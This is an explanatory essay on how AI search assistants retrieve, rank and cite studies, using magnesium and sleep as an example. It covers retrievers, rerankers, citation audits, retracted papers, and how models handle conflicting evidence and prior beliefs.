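# Should AI search assistants weigh the body of evidence or cite the first relevant study?

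## How an AI search assistant produces a cited answer

An AI search assistant is a language model that searches for documents and writes an answer citing them. The chatbots of OpenAI and Anthropic work this way when they search the web. *Why evidence synthesis matters in the age of AI* (Soares-Weiser, 2026) cites a UK poll of 2,000 people in which one in seven used chatbots for health advice instead of seeing their GP. The citations in an answer let a reader check a statement against its source, but they don't show whether that source is typical. On many questions, studies have found different results, so an assistant can cite one study correctly and still mislead the reader about what is known. The alternative to citing one study is to weigh the body of evidence, meaning all the studies that bear on a question, including those that disagree.

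Suppose two AI search assistants are asked whether magnesium tablets improve sleep. Their answers here are made up but draw on real studies. The first assistant says yes and cites a trial in which 46 older adults with insomnia took 500 mg of magnesium or a placebo daily for eight weeks, and those on magnesium improved more on an insomnia questionnaire. This summary is accurate. *The Circadian Diet in Age-Related Neurodegeneration* summarizes the trial in much the same way, but warns against routinely recommending the dose to older patients on the basis of one small trial.

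Another assistant answers that magnesium may help a little, but that the trial results conflict and the evidence is poor. It cites *Oral magnesium supplementation for insomnia in older adults* (Mah and Pitre, 2021), a review that searched for every trial of magnesium in older adults with insomnia and found three, with 151 people in total. In two of the trials combined, people on magnesium fell asleep about 17 minutes sooner. In the largest trial, with 100 people, magnesium did no better than a placebo on overall sleep quality. The answer also cites a newer trial, *Magnesium Bisglycinate Supplementation in Healthy Adults Reporting Poor Sleep* (Schuster, Cycelskij and colleagues, 2025), which gave 155 adults magnesium or a placebo for four weeks and found a small benefit.

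### Kinds of study and some basic statistics

The 46-person study was a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assigned people to take magnesium or a placebo, so apart from luck the two groups differed only in what they took. In an observational study, researchers compare people based on what they already do. For example, in *Magnesium supplements, sleep quality, and nocturnal leg cramps*, Stadie, Heinzer and Marques-Vidal (2026) grouped members of a Swiss population study by whether they reported taking magnesium. But people who choose a supplement may differ in other ways too. Muhammad Rishi, of the Indiana University School of Medicine, gave National Geographic the example of people with magnesium-rich diets, who may also exercise every day.

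A systematic review uses a stated method to find, appraise and summarise all research on a question. Mah and Pitre, for example, searched six databases and registers, got 152 records, read 13 articles in full and kept three. A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of several studies. A systematic review may include one, or its authors may decide that the studies are too different to combine. *Magnesium for sleep*, a page by the bedtime audio company Slumber Studios, describes a 2026 review whose authors judged its 12 magnesium trials too different to combine.

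An effect size measures how large a difference or association a study found. It can be expressed in natural units, like the 17 minutes above, or in standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals vary), which makes results on different questionnaires comparable. Schuster and colleagues reported an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which they call small. They had planned their trial around an effect of 0.45, a more cautious figure than the 0.69 found in an earlier trial in older people.

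The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new participants. It shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so halving it takes about four times as many people. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors (1.96) on either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. Mah and Pitre's 17-minute result has an interval from 7.4 to 27.3 minutes, so its standard error is (27.3 − 7.4) / (2 × 1.96), or about 5 minutes.

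Zero is well outside that interval, so chance alone is a poor explanation of the result. But the interval accounts only for chance. The 17-minute estimate comes from just 55 people, and none of the three trials reported how the researchers randomised people or kept them unaware of what they were taking. For reasons like these, Mah and Pitre rated the certainty of the evidence (how confident one can be that an estimate is close to the truth) as low or very low for every outcome.

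### From the question to the citations

Engineers call the general technique retrieval-augmented generation. The system first fetches documents, and the model then writes from them. In the simplest systems, the steps run in a fixed order, and the two magnesium answers can start to differ at nearly any of them.

The model may first decide whether to search. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers, its model Claude searches when an answer depends on changing information and otherwise often answers from what it learned in training. When a model does search, the query sent to the search engine often differs from the user's wording. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that rewrite the question, split it into parts, or draft a hypothetical answer and look for documents that resemble it. This last method is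 risky for a disputed question, because a draft that begins "magnesium improves sleep" will tend to bring back documents that agree. Tang and colleagues make the general point that the retriever matches the added text whether or not the documents support it.

If the first assistant searched for "magnesium improves sleep study" and the second for "magnesium insomnia randomised trials review", their answers began to differ with the choice of search terms, before either model had read any evidence.

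The retriever fetches candidate documents for a query and ranks them by how closely their wording or meaning matches it. Most systems have already split the documents into passages, so the model may get a trial's results without the paragraph on its weaknesses. The positive trial is a nearly ideal match for the first assistant's query, and the results of other trials don't affect that match.

A reranker then reorders the fetched documents before the model reads them. Tang and colleagues explain that the retriever is designed to miss little, so the reranker is meant to keep only what fits. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the reranker passes only a selected subset of the search results to the model. So even a good query can lead to the first answer if the reranker keeps the 46-person trial and drops the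 100-person trial.

The remaining results go into the model's context, the text it can read while it writes. The context has limited space, and models use long contexts badly, often neglecting material in the middle. Anthropic's newer search tool therefore lets Claude write a small program that filters the results before they enter the context. This saves money and reduces clutter, but it adds another point at which a trial with an inconvenient result can be lost.

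The model then writes the answer, and it may mention only one trial even when both are in its context. Tang and colleagues raise this as a problem for testing, because evaluators who score only the final answer can't tell whether the system retrieved the missing evidence and ignored it or never retrieved it. The two failures need different fixes, since better search won't help a model that leaves out evidence already in its context.

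Last, the system attaches citations. Anthropic's *Citations* explains that software splits each document into sentences, and the model's answer comes back in pieces, each of which can point to the exact sentences that support it. In an example from the guide to the web search tool, a user asks when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model searches for "claude shannon birth date", gets a Wikipedia page, and writes the date with a link and a short extract from the page. One page is usually enough for a birth date. The same process attaches the 46-person trial to "magnesium improves sleep", and nothing at this step distinguishes the two magnesium answers, because every citation in both is correct.

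Developers can recover some of what is missing. According to OpenAI's documentation, the citations in the text show only the most relevant references, while a separate, often longer list gives every URL the model consulted. A developer who requests that list could find the 100-person trial on it. An ordinary reader who sees only the inline links couldn't tell whether the assistant had read the trial and passed over it or never found it.

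### One search or many

In the design described so far, each step runs once. Tang and colleagues write that a single retrieval cannot recover from a bad first query. *SoK* (2026) likewise criticizes the design because retrieval happens before any reasoning begins and the system has no loop for correcting it. An assistant that searched only for studies in which magnesium improves sleep would not get another chance to search for studies in which it doesn't.

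Here, an agent is a model that controls the search itself, reading the results and deciding whether to search again and for what. An agent could read the positive trial, notice that it had only 46 participants, and look for larger trials or a review. Companies now offer both designs. In August 2026 OpenAI described a fast mode, in which the model passes along what the search tool returns from the top results without any planning, and an "agentic" mode, in which the model analyses results and decides whether to continue. Anthropic says typical use is one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for comparative research.

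The extra searching is slower and more expensive. Microsoft warns developers that the most thorough mode can run for several minutes. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic: How we built our multi-agent research system*, quotes Anthropic as reporting that agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams of agents about fifteen times as many. Tokens are the word fragments that models process and customers pay for.

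More searching doesn't guarantee better evidence either. Anthropic's testers noticed that its early research agents consistently chose content farms, sites built to rank high in search engines, over academic papers and other authoritative sources further down the results. Adding guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions helped. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* describes an agent that repeats its loop until it has sufficient information, and what counts as sufficient depends on the task. An agent that only has to support "yes" with a source can stop after one search, once it finds the 46-person trial, but one that has to say what the trials show needs to search much more.

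### The two policies

An assistant can be instructed either to cite a relevant study that supports each claim or to report what the body of evidence supports, and how firmly. An answer follows the first instruction if each claim has at least one cited source that bears on the question and contains what the answer attributes to it. An answer follows the second if its conclusion is the one the relevant studies support when taken together, and if the confidence it expresses fits their strength.

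Schuster and colleagues mention a review that counted five magnesium trials, two with improvements in sleep and three without. An assistant that only has to cite a supporting study can say that magnesium improves sleep, citing one of the two, or that it doesn't, citing one of the three. Either answer would still meet that requirement after a sixth trial, however large and careful. An assistant that has to report the body of evidence can't give both answers, and the sixth trial might change the one it should give.

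An answer that cites a review instead of a trial can still fail to weigh the evidence. For example, "A meta-analysis found that people on magnesium fell asleep 17 minutes sooner" is accurate but leaves out that the analysis covered 55 participants and that the certainty of the evidence was low. An answer that does weigh the evidence still needs citations, because readers need a source for each study it describes.

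The best-known public case for weighing the body of evidence comes from Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews in health care. Its chief executive, Soares-Weiser, argues that chatbots retrieve information from the internet but not systematically, so misinformation can displace trustworthy information. A systematic review brings together all the relevant research, using open methods meant to limit selective reporting and the researchers' own bias. It also reports how confident one can be in the findings and identifies what nobody has studied yet. Soares-Weiser considers this a much better foundation for a decision than a single study presented by an AI assistant.

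Cochrane has an interest in the matter because it produces reviews, and the essay argues its case without testing the two policies. The magnesium trials still support that case fairly well, since the first answer would give a reader more confidence in buying magnesium than Mah and Pitre think the evidence allows. But Mah and Pitre stopped searching in October 2020, so an assistant that relied on their review alone would miss the 155-person trial. Cochrane accepts that reviews need to move faster, and its *Reimagining evidence synthesis for a changing world* proposes a more dynamic system that would always give decision-makers the latest evidence.

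The first attraction of simply citing a study is speed. An answer in seconds is useful to someone who would never wait for a review or pay for an agent to read forty papers. But in FHI 360's *Why we need to explore the use of AI in evidence synthesis*, James Thomas, a senior scientific editor of the *Cochrane Handbook*, warns that decision-makers may come to rely on less robust AI syntheses because they are ready in time for the decision.

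A claim from a single study is also easier to trace. A reader can open the 46-person trial, find the sentence and check in a minute whether the assistant reported it correctly. "The evidence is poor and may point to a small benefit" is harder to check. Unless someone has published a review with that conclusion, no single passage contains it, and the reader would have to weigh the evidence again.

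The most serious attraction of an assistant that only cites is that it appears to make no hidden judgements. Weighing evidence requires judging which studies count, which have serious flaws, and whether they are alike enough to combine, and experts differ on these questions. Mah and Pitre combined a trial in people with insomnia with one in 12 healthy volunteers. They called the literature too weak for well-informed recommendations, yet concluded that the trials may support magnesium for insomnia symptoms, partly because it is cheap. Slumber Studios quotes the 2026 review as concluding that the evidence does not support magnesium as a routine treatment. Readers can see where the two reviews diverge because both teams published their methods, but they could not examine or dispute the judgements of an assistant that didn't disclose them.

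The objection is a strong one when an assistant weighs studies without showing the reader how. It is a weaker defence of citing one study, because picking one trial out of five is also a judgement. The query, the retriever or the reranker put the positive trial first, and the reader sees none of that process.

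## How sources are selected

An AI search assistant can weigh only the studies its search finds, so the retriever determines much of the answer before the language model reads anything. The retriever ranks documents by how well they match the query, so a bad study can rank as high as a good one.

### Ranking by similarity

A similarity retriever relies on an encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector, meaning a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts about similar things get similar vectors. The encoder processes every document in advance. When a query arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the retriever compares this with the documents' vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

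cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the query's vector and d is the document's. To get q · d, the retriever multiplies each number in q by the number in the same position in d and adds up the products. Each length, |q| or |d|, is the square root of the sum of that vector's squared numbers. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

Suppose each text's vector has only three numbers, which stand for magnesium, sleep and everything else the text is about. (The numbers in real vectors don't have such clear meanings.) The query "does magnesium improve sleep" has the vector (1, 1, 0), with a length of 1.41. The index holds a 40-person trial titled "Magnesium improves sleep" and a review of 30 trials of various supplements for insomnia, with 5,000 participants.

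| Document | Vector d | q · d | Length of d | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40-person trial | (3, 3, 1) | 6 | 4.36 | 0.97 |
| Review of 30 trials | (2, 2, 3) | 4 | 4.12 | 0.69 |

The trial easily outranks the review because it covers little besides the query's topic. The review also covers zinc, doses and side effects, which makes its vector less similar to the query's. Splitting the review into passages helps, since its paragraph on magnesium might match as well as the trial does. But that paragraph then gets no more weight than a passage from a single trial, although it may summarise several trials.

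The formula has no term for how the researchers assigned treatments, how many people took part, or whether a later trial contradicted the result. These facts affect the score only through the paper's wording. If the trial had 4,000 participants instead of 40, the vector would hardly change. If the journal retracted the paper after the encoder had processed it, the vector wouldn't change. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic*, an essay on medical AI, describes cosine similarity as a measure of topical overlap, not of the quality of evidence.

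Some retrievers do badly at finding the passage that answers the question. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores retrievers gave to pairs of documents that differed in one respect, across 250 queries. Shorter documents scored higher, as did documents that opened with the relevant sentence, repeated the name in the query or spelled it the same way. When a document without the answer had several of these advantages, the retrievers ranked the document with the answer above it less than 10% of the time. These were open models several years old, and the questions were about simple facts such as the publisher of a video game, so the 10% figure may not hold for current assistants. Still, these biases would favour a short abstract that opens with its claim over a long review that reaches its result on page 20.

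### Keywords, hybrid search and the cut-off

Keyword search, an older method, compares the words themselves. The standard formula, BM25, gives a document points for each query word it contains:

points = IDF × tf × (k + 1) / (tf + k × (1 − b + b × L))

Here tf is the number of times the word appears, L is the document's length divided by the average length, and IDF is a weight that is larger for rarer words. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) uses k = 1.5 and b = 0.75. With these settings, ten mentions in a document of average length score about 2.2 times as much as one mention, and a single mention in a document twice as long scores about 30% less. BM25 also does not measure the quality of a study.

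Keyword search does well with unusual names. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) tested a similarity retriever that worked well for common names but quickly got worse for rarer ones, while BM25, a keyword method, declined less. An obscure drug name could cause the same problem. Document length also matters. In *SAGE* (2026), BM25 beat similarity retrievers at finding scientific papers for research agents. On another test, with documents half as long and answers usually near the start, similarity retrievers did better. Hybrid search runs both methods and merges the lists, so it may still find a study that one method misses.

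Similarity search also needs a cut-off. A Boolean search, which combines keywords with AND and OR, returns every record that meets its conditions. But Tay (2026) explains in *The Return of the Hit Count in academic AI search?* that every document is similar to a query to some degree, so a similarity search of 50 million papers could rank all 50 million. Tools therefore show only the top results. Scopus's semantic search stops at 100. In one of Tay's searches, JSTOR's tool displayed 52 results selected from 10,526. A study just below the cut-off has no influence on the answer, however good it is. Searching again with new wording helps because each query gets its own list, but it helps little if every query contains "magnesium improves sleep".

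The cut-off does the most damage when a few new studies contradict many old ones. For years, opening a blocked coronary artery seemed obviously necessary. The COURAGE trial challenged this for patients with stable angina, a form of chest pain, and the ISCHEMIA trial strengthened the challenge. This is a medical reversal, in which rigorous research finds that an accepted treatment is no better than what it replaced, or worse. In a count by Prasad and Cifu, cited in a Sensible Medicine essay, reversals made up about 13% of the articles on medical practice in one year of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to the essay, a search on stable angina just after COURAGE would have found more papers for stents, which hold arteries open, than against them.

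Suppose that 40 papers support an old treatment, three newer ones find that it doesn't work, and all 43 match the query equally well, so their order is random. An assistant that reads the top five has a 68% chance of missing all three newer papers (38 × 37 × 36 / (43 × 42 × 41)). If it reads the top 20, the chance falls to 14%. But on average those 20 include only one or two of the newer papers, so an assistant that just counted papers would still get the answer wrong.

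### Paywalls and repeated runs

An assistant often can't open the papers it finds. If a paper is behind a paywall, the assistant may have only the abstract, which gives the main result but seldom enough detail to judge the methods. Mah and Pitre, for instance, had to read the full reports of the three magnesium trials they reviewed to find that none described how the researchers had randomised people.

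*Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a research agent limited to open-access papers and estimates that such systems may miss about half of the relevant literature, depending on the field. It cites a test by Lau and Golder (2025) in which AI tools with this limit found 39.5% of the relevant studies, compared with 94.5% for conventional searches. Paywalls may not explain the whole gap, since the tools also search differently from librarians.

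The references that models write show the same pattern. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), between 77% and 92% of the genuine references from ten models were open access, compared with 50% to 55% of published research. The papers cited by the two GPT-5 models also had a median of more than 1,000 citations. New trials that contradict an old result have not had time to collect that many.

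Publishers can also block assistants from using their pages. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google Search, the AI Overviews that Google shows above its results, and Gemini. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including Nature, Wiley and ScienceDirect, that often appeared in the other two. All 21 block the crawler that Google uses for Gemini. AI Overviews were also less likely to cite sites that block this crawler, even though Google lets AI Overviews use those pages.

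The same question can return different sources from one run to the next. Researchers measure this with the Jaccard index, the number of sources two lists share divided by the number of distinct sources across both. When Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same moment, the average index was 0.78 for ordinary Google results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports a 45-day study of four AI search engines with daily values of about 0.34 to 0.42. At those values, two lists of ten sources share five or six.

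Some of the variation comes from the search terms. In *Ask Again* (2026), Perplexity kept to one search query in 298 of 400 sets of repeated runs, while ChatGPT did so in 2. Users may not notice the variation, because answers to identical queries often read alike even when their sources differ substantially, according to *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026). So one user might get an answer based on the 46-person trial, and another might get an equally confident answer based on Mah and Pitre's review.

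### Audits of deployed assistants

Outsiders can't see how commercial assistants rank documents, so they study the citations. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations by 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The citations came from 24,069 conversations recorded between March and May 2025 on a public site where users compare two assistants' answers. News outlets received 9% of the citations. Just 20 outlets accounted for 67% of OpenAI's news citations, compared with 32% for Google and 28.5% for Perplexity. Among news citations to outlets with a quality rating, at least 90% went to high-quality outlets. But in 1,534 comparisons, the quality of the news sources had no detectable effect on which answer users preferred. If the same holds for medical studies, which Yang didn't examine, user ratings give companies little reason to choose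 better evidence.

Which sources are cited also depends on the assistant. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, put 11,000 queries to several systems. The 100 websites that an OpenAI model with web search cited most often overlapped by only 25% with the top 100 in Google's ordinary results.

AI search assistants sometimes cite pages written by AI. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about health, politics and the environment through their ordinary websites. They collected 26,266 cited pages, extracted text from 73% of them and ran it through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Pangram classified about 16% of these pages as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

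The true share may be higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. Even an accurate AI-generated page adds no evidence if it only summarises a study. If three such pages repeat the result of the 46-person magnesium trial, an assistant may count four sources in agreement when there was only one experiment.

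Citations also don't show everything an assistant has read. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared pages visited with pages cited in 13,929 answers from the same public site that Yang used. Perplexity's models visited a median of ten relevant pages and cited five, while Google's visited four and cited none. OpenAI's apparently visited two and cited both, but 7% of their citations pointed to pages missing from the logs, so the logs probably leave out much of what the models read. Companies have since replaced these models. Readers can't tell from the citations whether the uncited pages agreed with the answer or contradicted it.

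The sources an assistant cites may not determine its answer. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, collected AI Overviews for 3,611 health questions in September 2026. The overviews cited only 44% of the top five ordinary results for the same questions and leaned more towards commercial health sites. The cited pages supported an estimated 57% of the checkable statements. An AI model then graded the overviews for accuracy and completeness against criteria written by physicians. Overviews with citations earned 39.2% of the available points, and those without any earned 40.4%.

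Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may answer mostly from its training, or may write the answer first and then look for matching citations, but their data can't show which. In either case, a better retriever would improve the list of sources more than the answer itself.

### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers for serious errors or fraud, but the papers stay online and still match search queries. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers. Ten were the most-cited retracted papers on record, including Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism, and the other five were recent retractions. The researchers asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, and a summary of the paper. They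 also asked whether the journal had retracted the paper, and why. They asked every question twice.

ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, three tools made for researchers, didn't do so for any paper. When asked about the topic, Microsoft Copilot presented the retracted paper without a warning in 2 of 15 cases, the fewest of any tool, and SciSpace did so in 8, the most. Repeating a question changed whether the answer was correct in 3% of cases for ChatGPT 4 and 25% for Consensus.

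The sample is small and the tools date from mid-2025. The scoring was strict, since calling a paper "heavily criticized" counted as wrong unless the tool mentioned the retraction. But other tests found the same weakness. Thelwall (2026) asked three models without web access about 161 retracted articles in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* The models wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted in 82% to 88% of cases. A model can identify a retraction made after its training only by looking it up.

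A person can easily look up whether a paper has been retracted. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a test with a breast cancer paper retracted in May 2025. PubMed, the main index of medical research, and the publisher's site carried prominent warnings. SciSpace had apparently stored an earlier copy, and its chatbot replied that the paper didn't discuss whether it had been retracted.

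*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for this failure:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

An answer with ten supporting citations scores 0.9 if one of them cites a retracted paper without a warning. Because retractions are rare, a system that never checks for them may still average about 0.998 on ordinary questions. The score is informative only on disputed topics, where retracted papers are concentrated.

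### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is for the assistant to look up every cited paper in a retraction database before showing the answer. Labenbacher and colleagues favour checks at this stage because developers can't remove a retracted paper from a trained model. For general assistants, they prefer warning users about retracted papers to banning the papers, since someone asking about the history of vaccine scares needs to hear about Wakefield's paper. But a lookup won't catch a news story that repeats a retracted result. It also misses reversals, because journals don't normally retract an honest study when a better one contradicts it. Leaving the checks to users is slow. MSK Library warns that a thorough search with AI tools can take significantly longer than a traditional one.

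Another remedy is to limit the search to randomised trials and systematic reviews. For magnesium, this would remove pages from supplement sellers and keep the evidence that matters most. However, the filter needs reliable labels, which ordinary web pages lack. It would also discard observational studies, which may be the main evidence on rare side effects or on exposures that researchers can't ethically assign. A less strict option is to rank stronger designs higher without excluding the rest. Sensible Medicine recommends doing this and giving recent papers extra weight. Favouring recent papers would have helped in the years after COURAGE, but it would also rank a poor new trial above a large old one.

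Developers can also have the model write Boolean queries. Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, compared four tools with a librarian's searches over sixteen runs. Plain-language requests often returned too few papers and overlapped little with the librarian's results. Boolean queries produced more records that a reader could trace, though repeated runs still gave different sets. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* suggests repeating the search several times and warning the user if the sources change a lot. This takes several times as much searching, but the model needs to write only one answer.

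The most direct remedy for one-sided evidence is to search for contrary results. After finding the 46-person trial, an assistant could search for "magnesium no better than placebo for insomnia". This roughly doubles the searching and gives the model more to read. It is also risky on settled questions, because a similarity retriever returns its closest matches even when none is good. A search for evidence against vaccine safety will always return something, possibly Wakefield's paper. The assistant then has to judge whether the contrary results deserve any weight, which it can't do from their ranking.

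## What language models do when studies disagree

Even when a search returns both the positive 46-person magnesium trial and the larger trial that conflicts with it, the model still has to draw a conclusion from them. To study this step alone, researchers skip the search and give models hand-picked documents, so retrieval errors can't cause a wrong answer.

### Which page wins

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built an early test of this kind, called ConflictingQA. GPT-4 wrote contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Another model turned each question into two opposing statements, and the researchers searched Google for both. From each page they took the passage that best matched the question. Two models then labelled the passages as supporting yes or no, and the researchers dropped any with differing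 labels. The version for Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

The researchers showed a model one passage supporting yes and one supporting no, and recorded which passage its answer agreed with. A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. The researchers paired each passage with at least five opposing passages and tested every pair in both orders so that neither passage gained from its position.

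They then edited passages to see what would change the win rate. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or rewriting the passage in a neutral tone made no difference or lowered the win rate. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question raised it substantially, even though the line added no evidence. Passages whose vectors were closer to the question's also won more often, for every model except GPT-4. If assistants behave the same way, the retriever will rank a page higher when it closely matches the query, and the model will then be more likely to follow that page.

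Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing each passage was, from 1 to 5. The ratings were only weakly related to which passages the models followed, so a developer can't learn what influences a model just by asking it.

These models are now long out of date. They weren't given web addresses or dates, so they couldn't prefer a respected journal or a newer page. Ignoring the references may not have been a mistake, because an AI model had added them. Some of the pages only seemed to conflict. On whether coral snakes live in Africa, for instance, one page described the African species and the other only the American ones.

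Later studies have mostly used health questions with known answers, so they can show when a model is wrong as well as what sways it. There are three main explanations for why a model misjudges mixed evidence. It may favour the document it reads first, favour the answer it would have given without any documents, or give a poor study as much weight as a good one.

### The order of the documents

In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) tested the effect of the order of evidence using 920 yes-or-no health questions from *HealthContradict* (2025), a dataset that pairs each question with one web page supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. They ran six small models with publicly downloadable weights under five conditions.

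| What the model read | Mean accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No pages | 82.4% |
| Correct page only | 91.6% |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% |
| Correct page, then incorrect page | 82.5% |
| Incorrect page, then correct page | 71.4% |

When given only the incorrect page, the models did worse than a coin toss. When given both, they did no better than with no pages if the correct page came first, and 11 points worse if it came second.

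Reversing the order of the two pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of a model's answers, with an average of 18.6%. Since the answers are yes or no, each changed answer was right in one order and wrong in the other. Average accuracy was 11.1 percentage points higher when the correct page came first, so about 14.9% of answers were right only in that order and about 3.7% were right only in the reverse order. About four-fifths of the changed answers therefore agreed with the page that came first.

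This was hard to detect from the models' confidence. On the question of whether exercise can lower cholesterol, one page recommended regular workouts for people with poor cholesterol numbers, and the other said that exercise doesn't directly lower cholesterol. Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered yes with nearly 100% confidence when the page recommending workouts came first, and no with nearly 100% confidence when it came second.

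The effect varied a lot between models. Phi-4 was 19.3 points less accurate when the incorrect page came first. Qwen3.5-9B, the newest of the six, was only 2.1 points less accurate, which could be chance. But 11.4% of its answers changed with the order of the pages. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so a test that only compared accuracy would have missed them.

Other studies disagree about how general the effect is. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that Gemma 4, an open model from Google, reliably favoured whatever came first. This held for 10 of the 13 items in one test condition and all 13 in several others, but the size of the effect varied at least fivefold between conditions. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) measured how much each document contributed to a model's answer. The first documents contributed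 most when they were in ranked order. After the researchers shuffled them, the contributions spread evenly, which suggests that the models had responded to content and not to position. The results may differ because order matters most when two documents match the question equally well and contradict each other, as in the study by Han and colleagues.

Their results may also not carry over fully to AI search assistants. The documents were ordinary web pages rather than studies, and the models had 4 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the largest models have. The researchers took a one-word answer from each model and turned off reasoning mode in two of them. A model that reasons before it answers might compare the pages more carefully.

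### Declining to answer

An assistant that can't resolve a conflict could at least decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, for example by answering only the questions on which it is most confident. But when the models had read only the incorrect page, this method made them slightly less accurate on average, because they were often just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

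Han and colleagues propose a score that takes conflict into account:

score = (1 − α) × c − α × r

Here c is the model's confidence in its answer, and r is the estimated probability that the answer is confidently wrong, meaning wrong with confidence above 70%. The researchers estimated r from the model's confidence and the vectors of the question and the pages, using logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The weight α was 0.5 in the main tests. Suppose a model is 95% confident in two answers, but r is 0.1 for the first and 0.7 for the second. Their scores are 0.425 and 0.125, so an assistant that answers only its highest-scoring questions would drop the second answer before the first.

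When the models had read only the incorrect page and answered a quarter of the questions, their accuracy was 33.4 points higher with this score than with confidence alone. When they answered three-quarters, the gain was 7.2 points. When they had read both pages, with the incorrect one first, the gains were 14.4 and 3.6 points. But the researchers trained a separate regression for each condition, using cases where they already knew which page was incorrect and where it appeared. A real assistant wouldn't have this information, so it would probably gain less.

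A simpler check, which needs no training, is for the assistant to answer twice, with the documents in opposite orders, and report a conflict if the answers differ. By the averages above, this would flag 18.6% of the questions. About 83% of the remaining answers would be correct, compared with about 77% if the assistant answered every question with the documents in random order. The check would miss the roughly 14% of all questions that the models got wrong in both orders.

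### Prior belief

A model's prior belief is the probabilities it would give the possible answers before reading any documents. In medicine, this belief seems more accurate for well-known findings. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) had GPT-4o write questions from the abstracts of 8,533 Cochrane reviews. Without any documents, GPT-5 answered 67.8% correctly. Its accuracy rose from 59.1% on questions from the least-cited reviews to 79.1% on those from the most-cited. When the correct answer was that there was not enough evidence, GPT-5 gave it only 37% of the time.

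The researchers then gave GPT-5 documents to go with questions it had got wrong. It got 79% of them right when given the abstract of the review behind the question, 23% when given three other closely related abstracts from PubMed, and 10% when given random abstracts. So GPT-5 usually dropped a wrong prior belief when shown a clear statement of the right conclusion, but seldom when shown only related papers, though it isn't clear how many of those papers contained enough to answer the question. Some of the 21% that stayed wrong even with the right abstract may be due to faulty questions rather than prior beliefs. In a check of 100 questions, only 86 had answers fully consistent with the abstract, and faulty questions would be more common among those GPT-5 had "failed".

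A study by Kawada and Kellis (2026), *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how models combine a prior belief with new evidence. The researchers recorded the probabilities that a model gave to different answers, showed it an answer from an outside source such as a calculator, and looked at how the probabilities changed. They describe the result with this rule:

log(final odds) = w × log(prior odds) + shift from the evidence

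The odds compare two answers, and w is the weight of the prior belief. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, w is 1. On arithmetic problems, the models' weights were between 0.20 and 0.65. They still leaned towards their earlier answers, but much less than Bayes' rule requires.

For example, suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to a drug not working, which is odds of 9 to 1. It is then given a study that should divide those odds by 3. With w = 1, the odds fall to 3 to 1, so the probability that the drug doesn't work is still 75%. With w = 0.4, the prior odds first shrink to 9^0.4, or about 2.4 to 1. Dividing by 3 gives 0.8 to 1, or about 45%. The model now answers that the drug works, although the study should only have lowered the probability that it doesn't from 90% to 75%.

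Kawada and Kellis found that a model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had already assigned that answer a high probability. After a medical reversal, a model trained on years of papers in favour of stents might therefore readily accept one more, even with the COURAGE trial in its context. The same evidence could also help weaker models and harm stronger ones, which had more correct answers to lose.

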